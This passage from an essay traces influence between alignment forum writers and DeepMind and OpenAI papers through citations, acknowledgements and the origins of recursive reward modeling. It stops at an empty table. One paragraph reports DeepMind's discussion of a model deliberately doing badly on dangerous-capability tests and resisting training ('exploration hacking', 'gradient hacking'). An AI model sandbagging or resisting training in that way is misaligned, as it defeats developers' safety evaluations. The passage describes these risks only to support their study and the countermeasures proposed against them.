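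The 2017 RLHF paper, an earlier lab project, is a more obvious precursor to the agenda. Three of the agenda's six authors, Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, had also worked on that paper, and none of the six wrote for the series.

These dates don't rule out that the originals of the five reprints, or drafts of Shah's essays, influenced the agenda. Leike and colleagues say they want users to convey their intentions for the task at hand, which sounds like narrow value learning, a topic Christiano had written about in 2015. To support a claim of influence, someone would need to find a message, a set of notes or a dated draft from before the agenda.

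The series could also have influenced decisions made after February 2019, such as what OpenAI did after its first language model project or what DeepMind chose to study once Shah had joined. In DeepMind's case, the obvious rival explanation is again continuity, since Shah wrote the series and may have kept pursuing the same ideas after DeepMind hired him.

The dates also allow influence in the other direction, since an essayist was building on work by lab researchers a year before the series began. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt, Legg and two co-authors. It concerns regret, the reward an agent loses by failing to follow the best policy. Whatever policy the agent adopts, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt this to people. A machine with complete information about what a person does,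 but no assumptions about how rational the person is, cannot rule out a loss of that size. Legg was already at DeepMind, and he and Everitt later co-wrote the agenda.

### How large the overlap was

The overlap depends heavily on what is counted. The four lab papers of 2017 and 2018 have eleven different authors, and the series has five. Christiano is the only person on both lists, so he is one of eleven lab authors, one of five essayists, and one of fifteen people in total. But he is an author of three of the four papers. A writer could therefore truthfully report the overlap as 75 per cent of papers or 9 per cent of lab authors, depending on how large they want it to look.

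Adding two more papers barely changes the overlap. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) lists both, with their authors, in its references. One is a 2018 paper on Atari games, with six authors including Leike, Irving, Legg and Amodei. The other is OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarising text, with nine authors, the last of them Christiano. With these included, one of the twenty lab authors wrote for the series, and he appears on four of the six papers.

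Two larger studies looked at who writes about alignment, though neither set out to measure this. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv. They found that the number of articles per year grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022.

To sort the articles by subject, the researchers ran each title and abstract through a language model that turns text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. A clustering algorithm then used these lists to divide the articles into five groups. The researchers chose the number of groups themselves and acknowledge that the choice was partly subjective. They named each group based on who wrote the most in it, then checked the name against the group's most common words.

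| Group | Most prolific authors, with number of articles |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Levine 55, Abbeel 34, Dragan 29, Russell 23, Armstrong 22 |
| Alignment foundations | Armstrong 154, Garrabrant 95, Demski 94, Wentworth 57, "Diffractor" 44 |
| Tool alignment | Steinhardt 20, Hendrycks 17, Hubinger 14, Christiano 13, Kohli 11 |
| AI governance | Kokotajlo 21, Dafoe 19, Worley 11, Clark 10, Armstrong 9 |
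| Value alignment | Armstrong 54, Byrnes 32, Christiano 29, Ngo 25, Shah 25 |

Armstrong is among the top five in four of the groups, with 239 articles across them, but he never led a team at OpenAI or DeepMind. Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI, and Irving do not appear. Judging by these names, the most prolific writers and the people who ran lab teams were mostly different people, and Christiano was unusual in doing both.

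The value alignment group seems to show more overlap with the labs, because Christiano, Richard Ngo and Shah have all worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. But Kirchner and colleagues counted articles without recording where the authors worked when they wrote them. Some of Shah's 25 articles, including the value learning essays, come from his years at CHAI.

Their data also favour forum writers. They extended an existing collection of preprints from 2020 by hand, and when the number of papers seemed to fall sharply after 2019, they suspected that they were missing recent work. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it over the server's AI section. The number of papers it found had grown about as fast as the number of forum posts, so the apparent fall came from missing papers. The list of prolific authors still comes from the original collection. Since applied research tended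 to appear as preprints and theory on the forum, the list probably misses more work by lab researchers than by forum writers. The group sizes also add up to 3,201, rather than the 2,845 articles in the two sources, which is a reason not to rely on small differences.

Co-authorship is a more direct sign of contact between people. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 AI safety keywords and 102 AI ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed, and built a network of the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

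They found that 83.1 per cent of the links between co-authors joined people with the same label. The network also depended on a few well-connected people. The top 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and removing the 100 best-connected authors brought that figure to zero.

The second result is less striking than it sounds, because most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors and would exist without any division between the fields. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random and left the network unchanged, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the paths. The picture of two closed camps also fits poorly with their finding that 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed record.

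A more basic limitation is that Roytburg and Miller compared safety with ethics, so a forum essayist and a DeepMind researcher would usually count as members of the same group. Their data exclude preprints and forum posts and begin after the series had ended. Their method could be adapted by labeling authors as forum or lab and starting in 2015. It would still show only who had worked together, and an essay can influence a stranger who never writes a paper with its author.

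### Backdating and selection

Backdating means assigning an author's later employer to an earlier text. The value learning series is easy to backdate. If a reader looks up the authors today and credits Shah's thirteen essays to DeepMind and Christiano's two to OpenAI, lab researchers appear to have written fifteen of the eighteen essays (83 per cent), though no author was affiliated with a lab when their essays were first published.

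The mistake can support opposite conclusions. Someone who believes that DeepMind already employed Shah in 2018 will wrongly see its agenda and his essays as the work of one group. Someone who dates Christiano's essays to 2018 will treat them as OpenAI's thinking, but he wrote them as a student and took the ideas to OpenAI later. The study by Kirchner and colleagues could be misread in the same way. Jan Kirchner later did alignment research at OpenAI, but the paper gives only a private email address for him, so it would be wrong to describe it as a lab's account of its own field.

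The other common error is to choose cases by their outcome. A history of the forum's influence will feature Christiano and Shah, because they wrote essays and then spent years on lab safety teams. In a sample of only those two, every essayist joined a lab. Armstrong, Evans and Steinhardt wrote for the same series, on the same problem, and built their careers at universities, non-profits and a start-up. With all five included, two out of five joined lab safety teams. Even this sample is small and biased in the forum's favor, because Shah picked the other contributors himself. Hundreds of other people have posted on the forum, and most of them wrote fewer than five articles.

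The same check also has to be made starting from the labs. Amodei co-wrote five of the six papers counted above, more than Christiano, but contributed nothing to the series. Legg co-wrote three of them and Martic two. Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang and Daniel Ziegler worked on the summarising paper and are not among the essayists either.

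## Reading citations and acknowledgements when authors and cited writers overlap

A lab paper's citation of a forum essay is weak evidence that ideas spread from the forum to the lab if the essayist wrote the paper or had worked with its authors. Before counting citations, a reader therefore needs to know how the citing and cited authors were connected and what the cited text contributes to the paper's argument.

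A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Collect every reference to a forum post, personal blog or other informal text.
2. Set aside those written by an author of the paper.
3. Set aside those written by the authors' earlier co-authors and colleagues.
4. Sort the rest by use. A text may supply background, an example, a description of another approach or the reason for a design choice.
5. Read the acknowledgements for contacts that the references miss.

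The texts set aside in steps 2 and 3 may have mattered too, but a reader can't use a citation to separate the effect of an essay from the effect of knowing its author.

### How much shared people explain in patents

Economists have examined how much the results of patent citation studies change when they exclude shared people. In 1993, Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson used patents' citations of earlier inventions to test whether knowledge stays local. They excluded citations between patents owned by the same company. They also paired each citing patent with a control patent from the same technology class and date that did not cite the earlier patent, because an industry may cluster in one city for other reasons. In the United States, citing patents were up to six times as likely as the controls to come from the same metropolitan area as the cited patent. One popular interpretation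 was that ideas leak between neighbouring firms.

Breschi and Lissoni (2005), in *“Cross-Firm” Inventors and Social Networks*, repeated the test with 483 citations between Italian organisations and got a similar result. But some inventors had patents with several companies, so they could cite their own earlier work without it counting as a company citing itself. Breschi and Lissoni then removed every pair of patents with an inventor in common, and after that every pair whose inventors were linked through a chain of co-inventors.

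| Pairs included | Same city, citing patents | Same city, controls | Same region, citing patents | Same region, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 483 | 25.1% | 17.4% | 53.8% | 40.6% |
| 399 without shared inventors | 12.5% | 12.5% | 46.1% | 37.8% |
| 331 without shared or linked inventors | 8.5% | 10.9% | 40.2% | 33.8% |

Only 76 of the 483 citing patents shared an inventor with the patent they cited, but removing these pairs eliminated the entire city-level difference between citing patents and controls. This happened because the inventors usually stayed in the same city when they changed employers. About 90 per cent of those who had patented for two organisations had never moved to another city.

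At the regional level, the gap fell from 13.2 percentage points to 8.3 without shared inventors, and to 6.4 without linked ones. About half of it remained, though the last figure is only just statistically significant. The Italian sample was small, and a few very active inventors could have skewed it. Breschi and Lissoni (2009), in *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks*, found a similar pattern among US inventors in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry. Proximity mattered much less once they had accounted for mobile inventors and their networks.

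Judging outside influence on lab papers requires excluding self-citations as well as citations of work from the same lab. If Christiano cited his student blog in an OpenAI paper, a reader who excluded only OpenAI's citations of its own work would count that citation as outside influence.

The patent study also gives a reason to set such citations aside rather than delete them. No inventor in the sample was solely responsible for both patents in a pair. Each mobile inventor had joined a different team, whose members may well have learned from the newcomer, so continuity in one person's work can also lead to transmission to colleagues.

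Jaffe and his co-authors also had a control group, which claims about the forum usually lack. A reader could compare a lab paper with one on the same topic and from the same year by people with no ties to the forum. If both cite the same essay, personal contact is unlikely to be the only reason.

### The bibliography of DeepMind's 2018 agenda

The 2018 research plan by Leike and colleagues has 185 references, and eleven of them (6 per cent) are to informal writing on the web. Three of the eleven are unrelated to alignment research: a *Wired* article about the Go program AlphaGo, a page about hacking the game Super Mario World, and an estimate of how long it would take to watch every film ever made.

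Of the eight that remain, one is a post by DeepMind's safety team, with named authors including Vishal Maini, who also co-wrote the agenda. Amodei and Christiano had both worked on the 2017 RLHF paper with Leike, Martic and Legg, so step 3 sets aside two others, an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Amodei on faulty reward functions and a 2017 post from Christiano's blog on directions for alignment research.

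The remaining five do rather little in the argument:

- An Arbital page illustrates the worry that an agent might create other agents to help it.
- A blog post by Alex Irpan supports the point that deep reinforcement learning is still hard to use in the real world.
- Andreas Stuhlmüller's project page on "factored cognition", which means breaking reasoning into small steps, helps to describe an alternative approach.
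- Demski and Garrabrant's series on agents that are part of their environment helps to describe MIRI's research, which the authors consider very different from their own.
- A LessWrong post by Garrabrant supports their view that MIRI's results are, for now, better as sources of intuition than as direct solutions.

None of these explains why DeepMind should train agents with reward models. Demski and Garrabrant's series was one of the three that the Alignment Forum opened with, but Leike and colleagues cite the copy on MIRI's website. They do not cite the value learning series at all.

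The Christiano post that step 3 set aside is closer to an acknowledged influence, because Leike and colleagues list it among eight works whose taxonomies and problem definitions they build on. But the list doesn't show what each work contributed.

His formal papers have a much larger role. The authors cite the amplification paper five times and describe recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of supervised learning or imitation. The agenda also assumes that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, and the authors support this with an analogy from complexity theory that they credit to the debate paper, which Christiano co-wrote. A computer can take an extremely long time to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but it can check a proposed trip quickly. So there is good evidence that OpenAI's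 papers influenced DeepMind's agenda, but much less that Christiano's blog did.

### The impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is the best candidate for an idea from the series that affected the agenda. Neither of them had written a paper with any of the agenda's six authors, at least among the works it cites. The citation also has a clear purpose, since it helps explain why the authors do not simply rely on inverse reinforcement learning.

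Their two reasons are that behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward function and that acting out a preference is an inefficient way to communicate it. Telling a machine that you want coffee at eight every morning is easier than making coffee at eight for several days while it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports only the first reason. Leike and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Owain Evans and two co-authors for the claim that some assumptions about human rationality can be relaxed, and Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that the problem is impossible to solve in full generality.

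That sentence covers much of what part one of the series says about human error, but both citations are to conference papers. The paper by Evans and his co-authors is older than the post he wrote with Steinhardt. The citing authors may also have read the posts, but the references don't show that they did.

It is also doubtful that the theorem changed the plan. For the basic difficulty, the agenda cites a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in which a reward of zero everywhere is already a solution. Leike, Martic and Legg had helped to train agents with reward models by June 2017, six months before Armstrong and Mindermann's paper came out. That paper built on a theorem by Everitt, Legg and others, so part of the argument started with two of the agenda's co-authors. The citation of Armstrong and Mindermann is good evidence that the team knew the result and found it useful for explaining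 their choice of method, but they appear to have made that choice first.

### What the acknowledgements add

Leike and colleagues thank people at DeepMind, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute for discussions. They particularly thank 38 people by name for detailed feedback, starting with Christiano and including Irving, Evans, Amodei, Stuhlmüller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Together with the bibliography, this list gives a fair picture of how close each of the five essayists was to the agenda.

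| Essayist | References they wrote or co-wrote | Thanked for feedback | Shortest co-author link to the agenda's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 7 | Yes | Direct, through the 2017 RLHF paper |
| Evans | 6 | Yes | Direct, through a 2016 paper with Krueger and Leike |
| Armstrong | 5 | No | Two steps, through Laurent Orseau of DeepMind |
| Steinhardt | 1 | No | Two steps, through Christiano or Amodei |
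| Shah | 0 | No | None in the bibliography |

Steinhardt's one reference is a paper he wrote with Christiano, so the essayists account for 18 references in all. None of these is an essay from the series. A reader who searched only for the essayists' names would find nearly 10 per cent of the bibliography and might conclude that the series had been very influential.

The links come only from papers in the agenda's bibliography, so shorter ones may exist. In earlier patent research, Breschi and Lissoni found that inventors were more likely to cite people close to them in the co-inventor network, and that a link of more than four steps made no meaningful difference. Four of the five essayists were within two steps of the agenda's authors, so some citations between the two groups would be likely even if nobody had read the forum.

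The thanks to Christiano show that there was contact before publication, but not who influenced whom. For example, the remark that recursive reward modeling is an instance of iterated amplification could have come about in three ways, all of which would produce the same citation and the same thanks. Leike may have started from amplification and adapted it. He may have worked out the recursive scheme separately, sent Christiano a draft and learned from his comments that the two were related. Or they could have discussed both schemes in 2017, when they were working on the RLHF paper, and lost track of whose idea was whose.

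People who comment on a draft can also take ideas from it. Christiano, Irving and Amodei, all at OpenAI, evidently saw some version of DeepMind's plan before the public did. If OpenAI later did something similar, these acknowledgements would be evidence that the idea could have come from DeepMind.

The list makes it hard to argue that the two groups were unaware of each other's work, at least by the time Leike and colleagues posted the agenda in November 2018. A draft from before Christiano's comments would help settle which group influenced the other. If that draft already contained the recursive scheme, his feedback can't have been the source, though an earlier conversation could have been.

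Acknowledgements also show contacts that citations miss. Eric Drexler, Toby Ord and Richard Ngo all gave detailed feedback, but the bibliography includes nothing they wrote. Armstrong has five references in the bibliography but is not thanked. The authors evidently knew his work even though he did not comment on the paper, so he is a better example of influence through writing than Christiano.

### DeepMind's agenda seven years later

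By 2025 an essayist was leading the work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. Its thirty authors include Everitt and Legg, who also wrote the 2018 agenda, and Irpan, the blogger cited in that agenda.

The 2025 bibliography is much longer, so a fair comparison is between the entries from A to J in each. The 2018 bibliography has 92 such entries, of which four (4 per cent) are informal writing about alignment, excluding companies' own blogs. The 2025 bibliography has about 317, of which roughly 25 (8 per cent) are forum posts, personal essays and similar pieces. One of these is a comment that Christiano left on somebody else's post.

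These figures are approximate, partly because informal writing is hard to spot in the references. Only four of the 25 are labelled "Alignment Forum". Most of the others list just an author, title, year and link, so a search for the forum's name would miss them.

Christiano wrote seven of the 25 alone and three more with co-authors. The alphabetical sample favours him because it includes C but not S, where any essays by Shah or Steinhardt would be. Even so, neither of his two value learning essays is among these ten, and Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is no longer in the references. Informal writing appears much more often than in 2018, but if anything, less of it relates to the series.

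Steps 2 and 3 remove at least 18 of the 25. One is a post co-written by Neel Nanda, an author of the agenda. Ten are Christiano's, removed because he wrote a 2017 paper with Legg. The other seven also have authors who had written papers with somebody on the DeepMind team. The agenda has thirty authors and the 2018 paper has six, so the agenda has far more co-authors to exclude. The higher rate of removal therefore doesn't by itself mean the field had become more closed.

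Step 3 can also discard real influence. Suppose a DeepMind researcher read an essay in 2019, wrote to its author and published a paper with him in 2022. By 2025 the procedure would count the essay as a colleague's work, even though it had brought them together. A careful reader would check whether the essay came out before the first joint paper. Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, for example, came out in 2014, three years before his paper with Legg.

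Two forum posts by Evan Hubinger fall under step 3 because he co-wrote a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, with Vladimir Mikulik, one of the agenda's core contributors. They are still worth a closer look because they bear on a practical problem, which is that a model might deliberately do badly when developers test it for dangerous abilities. If developers use reinforcement learning to bring out an ability, the model can avoid improving by never trying the actions that would earn a reward. Shah and colleagues call this "exploration hacking" and cite Hubinger's 2023 post for the term. Supervised training on examples of good performance is harder to resist, because the model would have to withstand or manipulate the changes that training makes to it. They call this "gradient hacking" and cite his 2019 post. They conclude that developers should use several methods and compare the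 results.

These posts have a clearer role in the argument than any informal citation in the 2018 paper, because they appear in the reasoning behind a recommendation. But we can't tell from the citations whether the ideas reached the DeepMind team through the posts or through Mikulik. Shah and colleagues also cite Hubinger for the names of the two problems, and might have given the same advice without those names.

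At most seven pieces remain, by Beth Barnes, Collin Burns, Ajeya Cotra and Andrew Critch. The influence of Burns's post is hard to judge. Burns, Steinhardt and their co-authors had proposed that a language model might represent truth in a few directions among its internal activations. Researchers including Shah tested the idea and, in 2023, reported theoretical and experimental problems with it. The proposal clearly affected work at DeepMind, but the agenda cites Burns's forum post together with the formal paper it accompanied, so that effect can't be credited to the post alone.

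The acknowledgements changed too. Shah and colleagues name ten people, one of whom is also an author, and thank many other researchers at Google DeepMind. They name nobody from outside the company. That could mean fewer outsiders saw the draft, but it doesn't mean the authors had less contact with essayists. Victoria Krakovna and Zac Kenton, who appear in the 2018 agenda's acknowledgements, had become authors, and so had Shah.

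### Courtesy citations and missing ones

Some citations give a text too much credit. An author may cite a text because its writer commented on the draft, or because leaving out a well-known colleague would look rude. One check is to imagine the paper without the reference. The 2018 authors' remark about deep reinforcement learning would still have two other sources without Irpan's post, but if the debate paper were not cited, readers would not know where the analogy with complexity theory came from.

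The opposite error, overlooking a post's influence, is easier to make because a missing reference is hard to notice. Christiano had written about amplification on his blog before the October 2018 paper, but Leike and colleagues cite only the paper for the method. They likewise cite a conference paper for Armstrong's argument. Researchers generally prefer to cite the formal version, so a post that had an effect may disappear from later bibliographies once its author publishes a paper. To correct for this, a reader can trace each important formal citation back to the first public version of the idea, then ask which version the citing authors could have read.

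Other ideas may appear without a citation to a similar essay. The 2018 agenda discusses agents that look only one step ahead and choose whichever action a person is likely to rate best. Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, which the 2025 agenda cites and the 2018 one does not, makes a similar proposal. But Leike and colleagues attribute the approach to TAMER, a research programme that dates from 2009, five years before the essay, so they may not have drawn on Christiano at all.

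### Starting from the famous papers

A study's starting point can also determine which earlier work it finds. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers mean by "values", starting from four "seed" papers with more than 1,000 citations each. One was the 2017 RLHF paper, and the other three were later papers from OpenAI and Anthropic on training language models. They searched an academic database for papers on value alignment that cited the four and found 576. They ranked these by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94.

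Of the 94 papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Smart and colleagues trace this habit to economics, especially the theory that people's choices reveal what they want.

The method is reasonable for their purpose, but it would leave a gap in a history of where the ideas came from, because every seed is a lab paper and the search runs forward in time. Christiano's 2015 essays could not cite a paper from 2017. Shah's essays could have, but a search of academic papers ranked by citations is unlikely to pick up forum posts. The seeds also affect the percentages, because all four papers are about training models on human preferences, and papers that cite them will tend to discuss preferences.

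The 2018 agenda is in the sample, and Smart and colleagues quote its claim to be neutral between ethical outlooks. If they had followed its references back one step, they would have reached Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to inferring values from behaviour, as well as Christiano's blog. Starting from the forum would create the opposite bias, since every chain of influence would then begin with an essay. A reader comparing the two accounts should search forward from the essays and backward from the lab papers, and look most closely at the links that appear in only one search.

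## Checking whether similar ideas arose independently

Scientists often make the same discovery without knowing about each other's work. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton called these discoveries "multiples". Some are made at nearly the same time and others years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 examples by 1922. Merton argued that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to a problem, somebody is almost bound to solve it.

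Merton had put this more strongly two years earlier. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once need explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises one of his arguments, which is that scientists' concern for priority suggests others would have made a lone discovery if someone hadn't made it first. In this form the theory is hard to test, because repeated and unrepeated discoveries both count in its favour. It is a reason to take convergence seriously, but it can't show that a particular team at DeepMind reached a particular idea independently.

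Merton also admitted that discoveries are "inevitable" only under conditions nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many people tried and failed. If too few people work on a problem, it may go unsolved for a long time. Alignment research was a very small field in 2018, so it would be rash to assume that any given idea in it was bound to arise independently more than once.

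Merton rejected an old argument that when several people make the same discovery independently, all but one of them are superfluous. A discovery can be published and ignored until somebody makes it again, and several independent versions have a better chance of being noticed. On this view, Christiano could deserve credit for having an idea first, and DeepMind's researchers could also deserve credit for working it out themselves and getting others to take it up. Merton thought the greatest scientists make many discoveries that others also make independently, because each does alone what would otherwise take several other people. If several groups' work resembles something Christiano wrote, that may be because he wrote about so much of the problem.

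### Five things to check

The evidence for independence usually comes from five places:

- Prior exposure: whether the later group had read or heard about the earlier idea, and what they took it to be.
- Shared colleagues: whether anyone could have carried the idea between the groups in conversation.
- Vocabulary: whether the groups use different terms. This is weak evidence, since a borrower can rename things.
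- Technical structure: what each method trains, on what data, and who judges the result.
- Early records: notes, drafts or talks from before anybody noticed the similarity. After that, people tend to describe their own idea with the other one in mind.

DeepMind's recursive reward modeling is a good case for trying these out, because the people involved discussed its origins in public.

### How recursive reward modeling works

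An ordinary reward model depends on the user's judgement, so it fails when the user can't tell good results from bad ones. The result might be machine code, or a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects appear only later.

Leike and colleagues propose that the user evaluate each new agent with help from one trained earlier. Agent A₁ helps the user evaluate A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. Helping with the evaluation has to be easier than the task being evaluated. If an agent is writing a fantasy novel, the user may not have time to read every draft, but helpers can summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

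Leike's slides *Scalable agent alignment* (2019) used evaluating a research paper as an example. Helpers check whether the paper is well written and novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct, and the user combines their answers into a verdict. The checks have to cover every aspect of the work, because training gives the agent no reason to get an unchecked aspect right. Leike and colleagues left open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one agent to the next.

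They distinguish recursive reward modeling from an alternative, imitating expert reasoning, in which a model learns to break up a question as an expert would. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, for example, the model splits the problem into smaller questions about the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combines the answers. Engineers can run many copies of this model, or train another one to give the final answer directly. In recursive reward modeling, the user judges only the outcome, so nobody has to show the agent how to reason.

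The two are easy to confuse. A forum reader asked how splitting 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 could fit the logical notation in DeepMind's paper. Leike replied that this sounded like imitating expert reasoning. In his method, one agent proposes a plan x, and another proposes y, the largest weakness it can find in the plan. The user then decides whether the plan passes, written φ(x, y). The first agent needs a plan that passes whatever weakness the second one raises:

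∃x ∀y φ(x, y).

Only the evaluation is divided up. The agent that makes the plan can do so however it likes.

### The November 2018 exchange

Vika (2018) announced DeepMind's paper on the Alignment Forum on 20 November, in *New safety research agenda*. Wei Dai, a forum member, asked whether the plan was a subset of Christiano's agenda, and linked to a post in which Christiano had already proposed something very similar. If so, Dai would be glad that Christiano's approach would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind probably wouldn't produce a separate approach.

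Leike answered that he wasn't entirely sure. When his team developed recursive reward modeling, they had thought amplification was something quite different, the approach they ended up calling imitating expert reasoning after consulting Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller about the name. By the time of the exchange, he understood amplification so broadly that debate and even AlphaGo seemed to be instances of it, and he found it hard to see what wasn't. He passed the question on to Christiano.

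Christiano said that recursive reward modeling fit his framework, "though my understanding is that it was arrived at mostly independently". He had meant iterated amplification mainly as a tool for analysis, not as a way to claim an area of research, and thought he had probably been naive to expect the two to stay separate without much more care. He hoped he hadn't made it too much harder for others to get due credit for ideas that happened to fit the framework.

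Another reader had pointed out that DeepMind's announcement described the method as an instance of iterated amplification, but Dai still wanted to know what was new. He replied that Christiano's post had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively, so either he was missing something or the team hadn't read the post. Nobody in the thread said whether the team had read it.

Leike had an obvious stake in his team's work being seen as original. Christiano's answer is more credible because he could have claimed the idea and didn't, but he was describing how other people had arrived at it, and he presumably knew that only from what they had told him.

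Merton argued that scientists are expected to be both original and humble, so they often play down priority even when they care about it. One of his examples is a book that quotes a description of the surgeon W. S. Halsted as indifferent to priority, then about twenty pages later includes a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated another man's work by five or six years. There is no reason to think Christiano was insincere, but a generous remark to a colleague is weaker evidence than a dated note would be.

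### Checking DeepMind's claim to independence

The claim of independence is weakest on prior exposure. By Leike's own account, his team knew something about amplification while developing their method, and Christiano's scheme had been public for some time. Christiano (2017) described "bootstrapping reward functions" in *Scalable AI control*, slides from January of that year. An expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. MIRI (2018) published a critique of Christiano's approach in May of that year, including some of his replies.

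Christiano's slides come close to DeepMind's method. They don't include having the agent help evaluate its successor's work, but that would be a small addition to what he wrote. Skinner warned that a writer can misunderstand a source and still get something from it, and Leike's team may also have done this with amplification. An idea about splitting up questions could have prompted one about splitting up evaluations.

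Shared colleagues don't support the claim of independence either. Three people who wrote the agenda had worked with Christiano before, and he commented on it before publication. His comments affected at least its terminology, as Leike's remark about the name shows. The published comparison of the two methods is therefore a poor guide to how the team first saw them.

Christiano and DeepMind's researchers used different vocabulary. He wrote about amplification and distillation, and they wrote about users, reward models and evaluation. But they had discussed terms with him, so they may have chosen some of theirs to distinguish their method from his.

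The technical structure is better evidence of independent origins. In the October 2018 amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five artificial tasks. One was to find where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. A hand-written program, standing in for the human, split each question into easier ones. Copies of the model answered these, and the model then learned to predict the combined answer. These experiments used no reward model, and their method of splitting questions matches what Leike says his team thought amplification was.

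However, Christiano and colleagues also suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the human and model working together, then train the model to maximise it. This is very close to DeepMind's recursive reward modeling, and they published it a month earlier. The two groups worked out different versions in detail, but Christiano's general scheme already allowed for DeepMind's.

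An omission from DeepMind's agenda is also slight evidence that the team developed it independently. Dai asked what would happen if an AI system changed the user's surroundings so much that the user's judgement became unreliable. He thought Christiano's agenda at least tried to address part of this problem. Leike agreed that the problem was important and said DeepMind was thinking about it, but considered it outside the paper's scope. A team adapting Christiano's agenda might have kept this concern, although authors leave things out for many reasons.

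Christiano's early slides establish that he didn't get his scheme from DeepMind's 2018 paper, but Leike's team has no similar public record to show that it didn't get its scheme from him.

### When a framework fits almost everything

In the exchange, Christiano broadly defined the two alternating steps of iterated amplification. Amplification is any procedure that makes an agent more capable, usually by calling on it many times, and distillation is any procedure that trains an efficient agent from a stronger expert. He didn't consider the human essential. He thought people would quite likely train AI systems this way even if they never read his work, because it suited the machine learning techniques of the time.

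Such a broad definition makes resemblances hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten workable methods would fit his framework even if they were developed independently. A method borrowed from him would certainly fit, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Fitting the framework is therefore almost no evidence of borrowing, and should move a reader who began at even odds only to a probability of about 53 per cent.

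Christiano's own comparison with AlphaGo Zero illustrates this. On 18 October 2017, DeepMind (2017) announced the program, which learned Go by playing against itself. Christiano posted *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* the next day. AlphaGo Zero learns to predict which move it will choose after searching and which player will win. It uses both predictions to guide 1,600 steps of search before each move, which produces better moves than the predictions alone. Training then brings the predicted move closer to the one the search chose, so the next search starts from a better prediction. In Christiano's terms, the search is amplification and the training is distillation.

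Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published a similar method, Expert Iteration, in the same year. Christiano's slides from January 2017 contain much the same loop, but he didn't claim that either group had learned it from him. He mentioned both groups' work as a sign that people would arrive at this structure anyway.

Later writers can easily mistake such a coincidence for influence. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes AlphaGo Zero in its related work section as a system that integrated the idea of Expert Iteration. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) covers both methods in its background section without presenting one as the source of the other.

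Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model from Berkeley, is as broad a framework as amplification. In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) concluded that every approach he surveyed could be cast as an instance of it. Fitting a framework therefore doesn't prove that an approach descended from it, or all of those approaches would count as descendants of Berkeley's work.

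The argument from breadth is weaker for one feature that amplification and recursive reward modeling share. Both use help from earlier agents to create a training signal for tasks that people can't judge alone. Far fewer methods do this than use the general loop, so it is better evidence of a connection. AlphaGo Zero, for example, can learn from an outside standard because a game of Go always produces a winner. Amplification has no such standard, which Christiano and colleagues call the key difference from Expert Iteration. OpenAI likewise described expert iteration as reinforcing a training signal that already exists.

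### Debate and amplification

Christiano told Leike that debate was not, on the face of it, an instance of iterated amplification. But he and Geoffrey Irving both believed the two were nearly equivalent, meaning that probably either both would work or neither would. In both, AI systems help people with smaller questions that bear on a larger one. In amplification, independent copies of the model answer the smaller questions, while in debate, debaters trained to defend a position answer them.

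Irving and Christiano were colleagues at OpenAI and wrote the debate paper together, so each could adjust his thinking to the other's long before anything was published. The similarity between debate and amplification is therefore not good evidence of convergence, as it would be if strangers had produced them. It doesn't show that debate came from amplification either. Irving may have worked out most of debate himself, but comparing the two methods won't reveal how much.

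Christiano found it encouraging that both approaches led to similar research questions. That agreement would count for more if the approaches had come from people who didn't work together. Dai cared about whether the methods would fail independently, and separate origins wouldn't guarantee that. Merton thought that independent discoveries of the same thing help to confirm it, but he noted that scientists have sometimes reached the same error independently.

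### Sources from outside the group

Much of DeepMind's method has older sources. Leike and colleagues discuss several of them, and their descriptions provide most of the comparison below.

| Earlier work | What it already contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
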